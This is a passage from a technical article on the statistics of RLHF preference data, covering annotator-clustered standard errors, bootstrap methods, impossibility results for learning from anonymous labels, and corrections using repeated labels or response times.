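With the 20 annotators giving 500 labels each, τ = 0.5 and I = 0.25, label noise contributes 1/2,500 = 0.0004 to the variance, which gives a naive standard error of 0.020. Differences in taste contribute another 0.25/20 = 0.0125. The total is 0.0129, so the true standard error is about 0.114, nearly six times the naive one. The design effect is 0.0129/0.0004, or about 32, so the 10,000 labels give the precision that the naive calculation would assign to about 310.

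If the estimated coefficient were 0.20, the naive 95% interval would run from 0.16 to 0.24. With the true standard error and the larger multiplier needed for only 20 independent units, the interval would run from −0.04 to 0.44. Because that interval includes zero, the analyst could no longer be sure that people like caution.

The formula also shows how to spend a labelling budget:

| Annotators | Labels each | Total labels | Naive standard error | True standard error |
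|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.114 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.014 | 0.113 |
| 40 | 500 | 20,000 | 0.014 | 0.080 |
| 40 | 250 | 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.082 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.041 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.025 |

Doubling the labels per person barely reduces the true standard error, because label noise was only 3% of the variance. But the naive standard error falls from 0.020 to 0.014, which makes the problem harder to see. Doubling the number of people cuts the true standard error to about 0.08, even if the total number of labels stays at 10,000.

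New annotators cost money to recruit and train, so one label per person is rarely the best plan. If adding an annotator costs as much as c labels, the variance for a given budget is lowest when each annotator gives $m = \sqrt{c/(I\tau^2)}$ labels. With the values above and c = 100, that is 40 labels per person. A developer who wants to learn each person's tastes would need more labels per person.

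### How good the approximation is

The design effect for a coefficient, $1 + mI\tau^2$, is nearly the same as the other design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, if ρ is about Iτ². In the example Iτ² is only 0.0625, but that is enough to make the naive standard error too small by a factor of nearly six.

With normally distributed tastes and an average taste of zero, numerical integration gives a correlation of 0.056 and a true standard error of 0.107, so the approximation slightly overstates both. The approximation gets less accurate as tastes vary more. In the earlier example of two types of annotator, where τ was 1.5, Iτ² is 0.55 but the actual correlation is 0.38.

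At τ = 0.5, ignoring annotators makes the pooled coefficient only about 5% too small, according to the attenuation formula from the discussion of panel mixed logit. If the average taste is 0.5, the bias is 0.023, which is roughly one naive standard error but only a fifth of the true standard error. For data like these, understating the standard error is a much bigger problem than the bias. The bias could matter more with a larger τ or a lopsided population.

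### The error for a particular pair of responses

Developers care less about single coefficients than about the difference in reward between two responses. Suppose the reward is linear in a list of features, and write c for the features of response A minus those of response B. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of tastes across annotators and $\mathcal{I}$ the information matrix per label, which is the average of $p(1-p)\,d\,d^\top$. Under the same approximation,

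$$\mathrm{Var}(c^\top\hat\beta) \approx \frac{c^\top \mathcal{I}^{-1} c}{Jm} + \frac{c^\top \Sigma\, c}{J}.$$

The quantity $c^\top\Sigma c$ is the variance, across annotators, of how much they prefer A to B. The design effect therefore varies with the pair of responses, and is close to 1 when annotators agree and large when they don't.

In this example, one pair of answers differs only in accuracy and another only in bluntness. Annotators' tastes have a standard deviation of 0.1 for accuracy and 1 for bluntness. With 20 annotators, 500 labels each and equal information about both features, the naive standard error is 0.020 for both pairs, but the true standard error is 0.03 for accuracy and 0.22 for bluntness. Multiplying all the naive standard errors by a common factor would not correct this, because it would overstate the uncertainty about accuracy, understate the uncertainty about bluntness,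 or both. Neural reward models, whose features change during training, need other methods for calculating intervals.

### Random response order and differences in taste

Labelling interfaces often show the two responses in random order, which helps with an annotator's habit of choosing whichever response comes first. One person's labels are still not independent, because random order does nothing about differences in taste between annotators.

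Let d be 1 if the more cautious response comes first and −1 if it comes second. Annotator i chooses the first response with log-odds $a_i + \beta_i d$, where $a_i$ is the habit of favouring the first position, with mean zero and variance κ² across annotators. Write $b_i$ for the difference between this annotator's taste and the average. The estimate of β depends on each label's score, which is d times the gap between the actual choice and the predicted probability. For small effects, the annotator's peculiarities shift the average score by

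$$\tfrac14\,d\,(a_i + b_i d) = \tfrac14\,(a_i d + b_i).$$

The taste appears without d, because d² = 1. It pushes all 500 of an annotator's scores in the same direction, so it adds τ²/J to the variance however many labels each annotator gives. The habit is still multiplied by d, so it changes sign whenever the order does. Out of 500 random orders, one typically appears about 22 more times than the other, so nearly all of the habit cancels. With κ = 0.5, the habit adds κ²/(Jm) = 0.000025 to the variance, a sixteenth of what label noise adds, and the naive standard error already includes it.

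If the cautious response always came first, the habit would add κ²/J to the variance, as differences in taste do. If most annotators shared the habit, it would also bias the estimate. Showing each annotator exactly 250 pairs in each order cancels the effect of the habit, and if tastes were identical, the true variance would then be about 6% lower than the naive one. This is an exception to Lee's remark that dependence can only reduce the effective sample size.

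The same problem arises in economics. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, simulated about 100,000 people in 100 clusters and gave each person a treatment with probability one half. The treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the rest. The regression residuals and the treatment each had a within-cluster correlation of 0.001. The Moulton formula uses the product of these correlations, so it would have suggested no adjustment. Yet the clustered standard error was 0.100, compared with 0.004 for the ordinary one, because the residual multiplied by the treatment had a within-cluster correlation of 0.5.

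An analyst of preference data could easily make the same mistake. If the file records "chose the first response", the correlation between one annotator's raw labels reflects their position habit, not their taste. To measure the correlation due to a taste for caution, the analyst has to recode each label as "chose the more cautious response", or work with the scores.

### The cluster-robust standard error

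The formulas so far require an estimate of τ² or ρ, and they assume equal workloads. A cluster-robust standard error needs neither. It keeps the coefficients from the pooled loss and estimates their variance from how far each annotator's labels, as a block, depart from the fitted model. MacKinnon and colleagues give the version for models fitted by maximum likelihood. For the Bradley-Terry model with linear features it is

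$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat\beta) = \hat H^{-1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{J}\hat s_i \hat s_i^\top\Big)\hat H^{-1},$$

$$\hat s_i = \sum_{k\in S_i} d_{ik}\,(y_{ik}-\hat p_{ik}), \qquad \hat H = \sum_{i}\sum_{k\in S_i}\hat p_{ik}(1-\hat p_{ik})\,d_{ik}d_{ik}^\top.$$

Here $y_{ik}$ is 1 if the annotator chose the first response, and $\hat p_{ik}$ is the fitted probability of that choice. Statisticians call the formula a sandwich because the term for variation across annotators lies between two copies of the same matrix.

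The calculation adds up each annotator's scores before squaring them, because squaring each label's score separately would miss the effect of a consistent taste. In the 20-annotator example, random noise gives one person's total score a standard deviation of about 11. An annotator whose taste is 0.5 above average has an expected total of about 62, because that taste shifts the expected score of each of their 500 labels slightly in the same direction. Averaged over annotators, the squared total is about 4,030, compared with 125 from noise alone. Putting these values into the formula gives 0.114 and 0.020, as before.

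A cluster-robust interval is centred on the pooled coefficient, so it can easily miss the average taste. Stata's *Intro 7 — Models for panel data* fits both a pooled logit and a panel mixed logit to fictitious data on travel choices. The pooled coefficient on travel time, which the manual calls "population-averaged", is −0.66, with a cluster-robust standard error of 0.17. The mixed logit estimate of the average taste is −1.51.

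### Few annotators and unequal workloads

The sandwich formula relies on having many annotators. Minimising the pooled loss forces the fitted scores to add up to zero over the whole dataset, so they vary less than the true scores. To compensate, software usually multiplies the variance by at least J/(J − 1) and takes its critical values from a t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. For 20 annotators, the critical value for a 95% interval is 2.09 instead of 1.96. If a single AI judge supplied every label, its total score would be exactly zero, so the formula couldn't produce a meaningful standard error.

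There is no safe minimum number of clusters. MacKinnon and colleagues reject the rule of thumb, used by some economists, that 50 is enough. They report that the usual method can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favourable cases and unreliable with 200 or more in unfavourable ones. For preference data, the greatest risk is probably an annotator who supplies a large share of the labels. In one simulation they cite, with 201 clusters and half of the observations in one of them, tests that should have rejected a true hypothesis 5% of the time did so nearly 50% of the time.

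Unequal workloads also make the estimate itself less precise. If annotator i supplies a share $w_i$ of the labels, the taste part of the variance becomes $\tau^2\sum_i w_i^2$ instead of τ²/J. Suppose one of the 20 annotators gives half of the 10,000 labels and the other 19 split the rest equally. The sum is then 0.263, the same as with 3.8 equally active annotators, and the true standard error rises from 0.114 to 0.26.

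*Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) derives the exact condition under which the usual methods work when some clusters are very large. It finds that 77% of the empirical articles published in two leading economics journals in 2020 and 2021 fail this condition. One proposed remedy reweights clusters by size. With preference labels, this would change how much each annotator's preferences count, which could change what the reward model estimates.

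A simple check is to leave out each annotator in turn, refit the model and see how far the coefficient moves. The results also provide a jackknife standard error:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}_{\text{jack}} = \frac{J-1}{J}\sum_{i=1}^{J}\big(\hat\beta^{(-i)}-\hat\beta\big)^2,$$

where $\hat\beta^{(-i)}$ is the estimate without annotator i. For linear regression, MacKinnon and colleagues find that this method tends to be more reliable than the standard formula, sometimes much more so. It needs J refits, which is trivial for a small logit model but expensive for a large neural network.

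### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap replaces the formula with resampling:

1. Draw 20 annotators at random from the 20 in the data, with replacement.
2. Include all the labels of each annotator drawn, and include them twice if the annotator comes up twice.
3. Refit the reward model and record the coefficient or reward difference of interest.
4. Repeat, ideally thousands of times, and take the standard deviation of the results.

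Resampling individual labels, rather than all of a person's labels together, would give roughly the naive standard error of 0.020, no matter how many resamples the analyst drew.

The cluster bootstrap works with any model and any statistic, so it is useful for rewards that have no convenient variance formula, but it can't make up for having too few annotators. A bootstrap sample drawn from 20 annotators omits seven of them on average. If workloads differ, the number of labels also varies between samples, depending on whether they include the busiest annotators. MacKinnon and colleagues do not fully recommend the method for nonlinear models such as logit, because researchers know little about how it behaves in small samples, and in some simulations it rejected true hypotheses far too often or far too rarely. Their preferred bootstrap, which randomly flips the sign of each cluster's residuals,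 is for linear regression.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested intervals on a similar problem, in which each person writes several texts and a program classifies them. Formula-based intervals were accurate only when they used the effective sample size and the right degrees of freedom. Anglin also compared the cluster bootstrap with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples people and then texts within each person. The hierarchical version was more accurate when each person wrote a moderate number of texts, but its intervals were too wide when each person wrote only a few.

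### When prompts repeat as well

In many datasets several annotators judge the same pair of responses, as the seven students did with 60 pairs of stories. Two people's labels on the same pair are then correlated too, because one response is clearly better in some pairs and the choice is close in others. Clustering by annotator does not account for this correlation.

Two-way clustering allows for both kinds of dependence. Let $\hat s_x$ be the total score of all labels on prompt x, and $\hat s_{ix}$ the total for annotator i on that prompt. The middle of the sandwich becomes

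$$\sum_i \hat s_i\hat s_i^\top + \sum_x \hat s_x\hat s_x^\top - \sum_{i,x}\hat s_{ix}\hat s_{ix}^\top.$$

The subtraction is needed because the sums over annotators and over prompts both include the dependence among an annotator's labels on the same prompt. It occasionally produces a negative variance, and MacKinnon and colleagues mention dropping the subtracted term as one solution. They add that the theory is less settled for two-way clustering than for one-way clustering.

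Suppose the effect of caution varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as its standard deviation across annotators. If the 20 annotators all label the same 500 prompts, the prompts add 0.25/500 = 0.0005 to the variance, and the standard error rises only from 0.114 to 0.116. If the 10,000 labels cover 20 prompts, the prompts add as much variance as the annotators, and the standard error is 0.16.

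Clustering by annotator already accounts for correlation among comparisons taken from a single ranking, like those in the InstructGPT data, because they all come from one person. Such comparisons don't by themselves require two-way clustering. Correlation between annotators who work for the same vendor is harder to handle. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* applies the design effect to 1,000 raters in groups of 200, each giving one label. With an assumed correlation of 0.1 within groups, the 1,000 raters give about as much precision as 48 independent ones. An analyst could cluster by vendor instead of by person, but a dataset with five vendors has only five clusters, too few for a reliable standard error.

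### A fixed pool or a wider population

All these corrections treat the annotators as a sample from some larger population. Abadie and colleagues argue that researchers often make this assumption without noticing, and that it can be wrong. In their simulation with 100 clusters, the ordinary standard error correctly measured uncertainty about the average effect in those clusters, while the clustered one correctly measured uncertainty about a larger population of clusters, of which the 100 were a small sample. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times with the same 100 clusters, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true average effect 95% of the time, and the clustered intervals contained it every time.

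In the final version of the article, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) show that the right variance lies between these extremes. If q is the share of the population's clusters that appear in the data,

$$V(q) = q\,V_{\text{all}} + (1-q)\,V_{\text{cluster}},$$

where $V_{\text{all}}$ is the variance when every cluster is in the data and $V_{\text{cluster}}$ is the usual cluster-robust variance. For the 20-annotator example, this means multiplying the taste term τ²/J by 1 − q. If the 20 annotators are a small sample of the public, the standard error is 0.114. If they are half of a company's permanent staff of 40 raters, and the company cares only about those 40, it is 0.082. If they are the whole population of interest, it is about 0.020. The estimate and the labels are identical in all three cases. Nothing in the labels can reveal q, so the analyst has to know how the annotators were chosen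 and whom the result is meant to describe.

The difference can be large in real data. Abadie and colleagues estimated the effect of attending college on earnings from a census sample of 2.6 million Americans. The ordinary standard error was 0.0012, and clustering by state raised it to 0.0269. But the sample included every state, so there were no unseen states to allow for, and their corrected standard error was 0.0035. They reject the common advice that unnecessary clustering is harmless, because clustering can make intervals far too wide.

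MacKinnon and colleagues keep to the traditional view, in which the data come from a random process and the goal is to learn about that process. Under this view, even a complete set of clusters is only one of many possible outcomes. Panel mixed logit is based on the same view.

For a general-purpose reward model, the wider population is usually the right target. The developers hired 20 people to represent millions of users, and a different 20 would have produced different scores. The smaller standard error suits narrower claims, such as that a company's current expert reviewers prefer the new model to the old one, but those claims don't cover any reviewers who later replace them.

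The clustered standard error of 0.114 measures how much the estimate would vary if the developer hired another 20 people in the same way. It doesn't correct for an unrepresentative pool of annotators. If the vendor recruits mostly young graduates, the standard error doesn't measure how far their tastes differ from everyone else's, and hiring more of them would only make the estimate for young graduates more precise.

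Analysts must also choose whether to treat prompts as fixed or as a sample, and this choice is separate from the one about people. Miller treats test questions as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions, because the aim is to measure a skill and not just performance on one list. *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing language-model tests, does the same. Someone who wants to know only which model does better on a particular list can treat the questions as fixed. A company might treat its reviewers as a fixed pool and its prompts as a sample of what customers will ask, in which case it should cluster by prompt and not by reviewer.

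## Theorems on what can be learned with and without annotator identities

Hiring more annotators shrinks the standard error, but it doesn't help if minimizing the pooled loss gives an estimate that converges to the wrong value. To see whether ignoring annotator identities changes what a reward model learns, we can assume unlimited annotators and labels. Sampling error then disappears, and any remaining error comes from the method.

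### A population that the pooled loss gets backwards

Suppose 70% of people have a utility difference of +1 between responses A and B, so they prefer A. The other 30% have a difference of −3, so they strongly prefer B. The average utility difference is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, in favour of B. Under the Bradley-Terry model the first group picks A 73.1% of the time and the second group 4.7%, so A wins

$$0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.047 = 52.6\%$$

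of comparisons. The pooled loss therefore fits a gap of log(0.526/0.474) = +0.10, in favour of A. Like the earlier example with a four-fifths majority, this population is lopsided enough to reverse the sign.

If each person gives one label, no other method can do better without further assumptions, because a population in which everyone had a utility difference of +0.10 would produce the same 52.6%.

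As with the cautious and blunt answers, a second label from the same person on the same pair rules out the uniform population, because one person picks A twice with probability 0.375 in the 70/30 population and 0.277 in the uniform one. The analyst has to know which labels came from the same person to use this difference.

Two labels per person still don't settle which response has the higher average utility. A population with half its people at +1.65 and half at −1.31 gives the same label distribution as the 70/30 population with one or two labels per person, but its average favours A. Distinguishing the two populations takes a third label per person.

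| Population | Average utility difference | Picks A once | Picks A twice | Picks A three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.526 | 0.277 | 0.146 |
| Half at +1.65, half at −1.31 | +0.17 | 0.526 | 0.375 | 0.300 |
| 70% at +1, 30% at −3 | −0.20 | 0.526 | 0.375 | 0.274 |

### Why the pooled loss follows the Borda count

With more than two responses, the pooled loss combines many win rates into one ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this ranking orders responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average chance of being preferred to the others. Their proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score.

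The reason is visible in the equation that the best-fitting scores satisfy. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, derive it for m responses and a small penalty λ that keeps the scores finite:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{b} P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) + \lambda\, r(a).$$

The left side is the observed average win rate of response a, which is its Borda count. The right side increases with the score r(a), so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

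This ranking can favour responses that nobody likes much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three equally large groups judge summaries. The first group gives a long summary a utility of 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. The second group swaps the utilities of the long and short summaries, and the third gives the medium summary 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries both have an average utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium. But the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so minimising the pooled loss ranks it first.

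A response's Borda count also depends on which other responses it is compared with. Shirali and colleagues construct a case with three responses in which raising one response's share of the comparison pool from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They also estimated utilities from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys and found that changing the mix of alternatives could alter the Borda ranking in 306 questions and the top choice in 136. Average utility doesn't depend on the mix, so a developer who wants to rank responses by average utility shouldn't expect the ranking to change with the sampling plan.

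Estimating the share of annotators who prefer one response to another does not require annotator identities. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) takes this share as the learning target. But a single score per response may not reproduce these shares. Dong and colleagues describe a cycle of three responses in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each two thirds of the time. All three have the same Borda count, so the pooled loss gives them equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair.

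### Impossibility results

Several theorems show that replacing the pooled loss with a better one wouldn't be enough, because the problem is in the anonymous labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider people who always pick the response they prefer. They prove that any deterministic method for learning scores from anonymous comparisons will rank average utilities wrongly for some population, even with unlimited data.

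Procaccia and colleagues prove a similar result for people who choose with Bradley-Terry noise. Even with only two annotators and two responses, any method's answer can be arbitrarily far from the average utility difference. Suppose A wins 60% of comparisons overall. If both annotators pick A 60% of the time, the average difference is 0.41. If one picks A 99.99% of the time and the other 20.01%, A still wins 60% overall, but the average difference is 3.9. That difference grows without limit as the first annotator's rate approaches 100% and the overall rate stays at 60%. Shirali and colleagues extend the result on rankings to any model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with utility.

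The example with 99.99% relies on an extreme preference. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, rule such cases out by keeping every utility between 0 and 1, and they measure how much average utility a method can lose. They multiply utility differences by a constant β before applying the logistic function. At β = 5, a person with the strongest possible preference picks their favourite 99.3% of the time. The *distortion* of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. With one label per person and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

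$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 2.5 at β = 5.

The proof uses a population much like the 70/30 one. About a fifth of people give one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The rest give the special response 0 and the others a small utility, say 0.1. At β = 5, each response then wins half of its comparisons on average, so the labels can't show which response is special. Yet its average utility is about 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

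If each person gives two or more labels, a method that considers each person's labels together might find the special response. Gölz and colleagues prove that, even with these extra labels, the same limit applies to any method that gives little weight to a response that loses to every other response by majority. These methods include the pooled loss, which can't find the special response because it ignores who gave each label. Recording annotator identities therefore helps only if the training method uses them.

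These are worst cases, but the pooled ranking can still match average utility for some populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it does if people's departures from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response, under a mild further condition. Normally distributed departures with equal spread qualify. The distributions differ when some responses are more controversial than others, or when a minority feels much more strongly about one response.

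The results for full RLHF have also become less alarming. Gölz and colleagues found that its distortion can grow exponentially with β when the developer penalises drift from the original language model. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced this growth to a mismatch between the responses in the preference data and those the original model tends to write. If the two match and the developer limits the range of the rewards, distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible rate up to a constant. Diverse preferences alone don't cause the exponential growth, although distortion proportional to β could still be large.

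### What repeated labels reveal about disagreement

When a response has a 50% win rate, annotators may all find the choice close, they may be divided into two firm camps, or they may have no preference and choose only because the form requires an answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases. Letting annotators abstain reveals how many have no preference, and asking the same person twice reveals how much of the disagreement is persistent.

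The second measurement is easy to make. Two different people from the 70/30 population give different answers 49.9% of the time, while one person asked twice gives different answers 30.2% of the time. If everyone had the same tastes, the two rates would be equal. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap is twice the variance, across people, of the probability of picking A. Here the variance is 0.098 and the gap is 19.6 percentage points.

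Distributional preference learning, the method that gave Siththaranjan's paper its title, can detect that anonymous labels follow conflicting standards, but it doesn't get the same information that annotator identities provide. It estimates a spread of scores for each response instead of a single score. The researchers tested it on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some conversations for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores with the helpfulness labels and 77% with the harmlessness labels, but only 53% with the two combined, which indicated the conflict between the two standards.

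Another version of the method, which scored each response near the bottom of its estimated spread, gave the harmful answer the higher score on 13.4% of prompts designed to trick a model into misbehaving, compared with 25.1% for ordinary training on the same data. But the method treats every inconsistency as variation in scores, so it can't distinguish a choice that everybody finds close from one on which groups of people disagree. It also doesn't recover average utility.

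### Correcting the loss with pairs of labels

Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to correct the training loss. Write $\bar\Delta$ for the average utility difference between A and B, and V for its variance across people. The pooled loss treats the overall share who pick A as $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$. A better approximation adds the next term that doesn't vanish:

$$P(A \succ B) \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V.$$

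The theory calls for α = 1, while α = 0 gives the usual loss. The correction requires V, and the researchers prove that no method that minimises a sum of losses over anonymous labels can estimate V consistently. Most practical training methods are of this kind. With pairs of labels from the same person they can estimate it as

$$V \approx \frac{P(\text{same person picks A twice}) - P(\text{picks A})^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}.$$

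A second network is trained to predict the joint outcome of two labels by one person. The labels may concern different prompts, so any dataset with annotator identities contains suitable pairs. But the formula needs the joint probability of two labels by one person on the same comparison. If nobody in the data repeated a comparison, the network has to extrapolate.

The correction makes the estimate worse for the 70/30 population. With α = 1 and the exact probabilities, the solution nearest to the pooled fit is a gap of +0.17, which is further from the true −0.2 than the original +0.10. Two labels per person can't distinguish this population from the half-and-half one in the table, for which +0.17 is correct. The correction undoes attenuation when tastes are spread fairly evenly around the average, but it can't detect a lopsided population.

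In a small simulation with three types of user, ordinary direct preference optimisation favoured a compromise between them. The corrected version with α = 1 moved towards the responses with the highest average utility, and larger values of α moved it further. The corrected version is therefore a promising approximation, but it needs testing on the population in question.

### When every type of person labels every comparison

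Suppose a developer could go further and have one person of each type label every comparison. Shirali and colleagues show that the unanimous verdicts then reveal the average. For two people with utility differences $g_1$ and $g_2$,

$$\frac{P(\text{both pick A})}{P(\text{both pick B})} = \frac{\sigma(g_1)\,\sigma(g_2)}{\sigma(-g_1)\,\sigma(-g_2)} = e^{g_1+g_2}.$$

With two annotator types, the log-odds among unanimous pairs equal the sum of the two types' utility differences, which is twice their average. With more types, the log-odds equal the average times the number of types, so a suitably scaled version of direct preference optimisation finds the right policy.

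A developer who keeps only unanimous panels can lose almost all the data when people disagree. For example, a panel of ten that matches the 70/30 population has seven people at +1 and three at −3. Unanimous panels would favour B by odds of about 7 to 1, which is the correct direction, but only about one panel in 10,000 would be unanimous.

A further theorem covers losses that depend on the responses only through the probabilities that the trained and original language models give them. If there are more than three types, any such loss that finds the right policy must discard every comparison with a split verdict. An alternative is to train a reward model for each type, average their scores, relabel the data with the average and then train the language model as usual. This uses all the labels, but it requires several reward models and enough data from each type to fit them.

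An experiment with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gives some idea of the benefit. The researchers relabelled HH-RLHF with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. They trained one reward model on anonymous labels, each from a random type, and another on unanimous labels. Using unanimous labels raised agreement with the true average utility from 89.6% to 93.9% for the reward model, and from 67.4% to 71.7% for direct preference optimisation.

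These gains of 4.3 points probably overstate what a developer could get for the same money. The researchers drew new answers from all three types until they agreed on every pair, which takes at least three labels per pair and often many more, while the anonymous dataset used only one. The simulated tastes also concerned only length, and the researchers did not test the cheaper correction based on pairs of labels in this experiment.

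### How many repeats are enough

The table showed that three labels per person can reveal something that two can't. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) worked out how many repeats are needed to rank language models by average utility. They call a particular user with a particular task a *context*, and in each context the user compares the same two models d times. If Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two models, d has to grow like log(1/Δ), and that many repeats are also enough. Halving the gap therefore adds a roughly constant number of repeats.

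Repeats are unavoidable because d labels per person determine only the population averages of p, p² and so on up to $p^d$, where p is the probability that a person picks A. The chance of any particular sequence of d answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most d, so two populations that match on those averages produce the same distribution of data. Their average utilities can still differ, because utility is the log-odds of p, which isn't a polynomial. The 70/30 and half-and-half populations are an example with d = 2. Such pairs exist for every d, but the largest possible difference in their average utility shrinks exponentially as d grows.

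An obvious method is to estimate each person's utility difference from their d answers, restrict it to the possible range and average over people. Aiyer and Shao show that this can require on the order of 1/Δ² repeats, because cutting off values outside the range biases the average. A better method uses the series

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

Here $p^k$ is the chance that A wins k comparisons in a row, so k repeats give an unbiased estimate of the k-th term. Stopping after d terms leaves a bias that shrinks exponentially with d.

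In the 70/30 population, the expected result of this method is +0.05 with one label per person and +0.08 with three. It becomes negative only once each person has answered eight times. The logarithmic expression omits a constant that depends on how strong preferences can be. People with strong preferences give nearly the same answer every time, so measuring the strength of those preferences takes many repeats.

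However, few users have to answer that often. Aiyer and Shao also designed a version that draws the number of repeats at random for each context and gives more weight to the rarer long sequences. In their simulations, it used between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per context on average. It still needs some long sequences and on the order of 1/Δ² contexts.

These results concern repeats of the same comparison, which ordinary preference datasets rarely contain. An annotator with 500 labels has usually judged 500 different pairs. Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. Collecting repeats would also be awkward, because the theorem assumes that a person's choices are independent once their utilities are known, and somebody who sees the same two answers eight times will probably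 remember their first choice.

Panel mixed logit does not need exact repeats because it makes stronger assumptions. If a few tastes determine all of a person's utilities, 500 labels on different pairs are repeated measurements of those tastes. Aiyer and Shao allow a person's utilities to vary from task to task in any way, so an answer about one task gives no information about another. Real annotators presumably fall somewhere in between. Another approach, the sign estimator, relies on symmetry in how utilities vary across people.

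Another option is to ask each annotator about more than two responses at a time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues that recommends collecting preferences over three responses when annotator types are unknown. A ranking of three contains several comparisons by one person, so it links those comparisons without requiring the annotator's identity.

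### Response time as a substitute for repeats

People tend to choose faster when they strongly prefer one response. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this tendency to estimate average utility from a single anonymous label per person.

They assume a drift-diffusion model, which psychologists commonly use for quick decisions. Evidence for A or B accumulates with random noise, and the person chooses when it reaches a boundary at b or −b. The evidence drifts towards the preferred response at a speed v equal to the utility difference. The probability of choosing A is σ(2bv), so the model agrees with Bradley-Terry if one ignores response times. In the 70/30 population, the minority who strongly prefer B would on average decide about 35% faster than the majority. An anonymous dataset with response times would therefore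 contain evidence of the minority's strong preference.

The estimator averages the choices, counting A as positive and B as negative and weighting each choice by a function of its response time. When the boundary is known, Echenique and colleagues derive the only smooth weighting that makes the estimator's expected value equal a person's utility difference, whatever that difference is. They estimate the boundary from the response times. As the number of people grows, the estimate converges to the average utility difference.

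They tested it on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. The target was the average of the tastes fitted to each person separately. They scored each estimate by how closely its direction matched the target's, with 1 meaning a perfect match. With 5,000 anonymous choices, their method reached 0.998, while the pooled loss levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994. These data leave little room for improvement over the pooled loss.

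Choices about money take seconds and look much the same each time. Comparing two long chatbot answers takes a lot of reading, and reading speed has little to do with preference. The method also assumes that all annotators have the same boundary, although some are more cautious than others. Standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times, so nobody can yet use them to check how serious these problems are, though recording the times would take very little effort.

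### Whether average utility is the right target

All these methods try to recover average utility, which a developer might not want. Shirali and colleagues argue for it formally. Adding 10 to all of one person's utilities changes none of that person's choices, so a ranking learned from choices shouldn't change either. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's utilities give rankings that are unaffected by such a shift. A rule that protects the worst-off person doesn't, because adding 10 can change who is worst off. An equal-weight average is then the natural choice. They add that the choice is really social and political, and that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

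Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-advice chatbot that learns from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States. Training with the pooled loss makes the chatbot leave out this information, which greatly harms a minority who need it. Maximising average utility would keep it in. But the researchers also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and average utility gives those people more influence than a vote count does.

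Logit utilities are measured in units of each person's own random noise, so an annotator at −3 may care three times as much as one at −1, or may just answer more carefully. Averaging these utilities assumes that a unit means the same for everyone, and collecting more labels from each annotator can't test that assumption. If it is wrong, the average gives extra weight to consistent annotators, whether or not they care more. Aiyer and Shao take no position on whether average utility is the right criterion. A developer who prefers to count each person's choice equally has little reason to pay for repeated labels from the same annotator.

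## Measurements of dependence among one annotator's labels

How much repeated labels overstate precision in a real dataset depends on how many labels each annotator gives and on the correlation ρ between them. Counting the labels only requires keeping records, but measuring ρ requires a careful study design, and several published figures that look like ρ measure something else.

### How labels are spread over people

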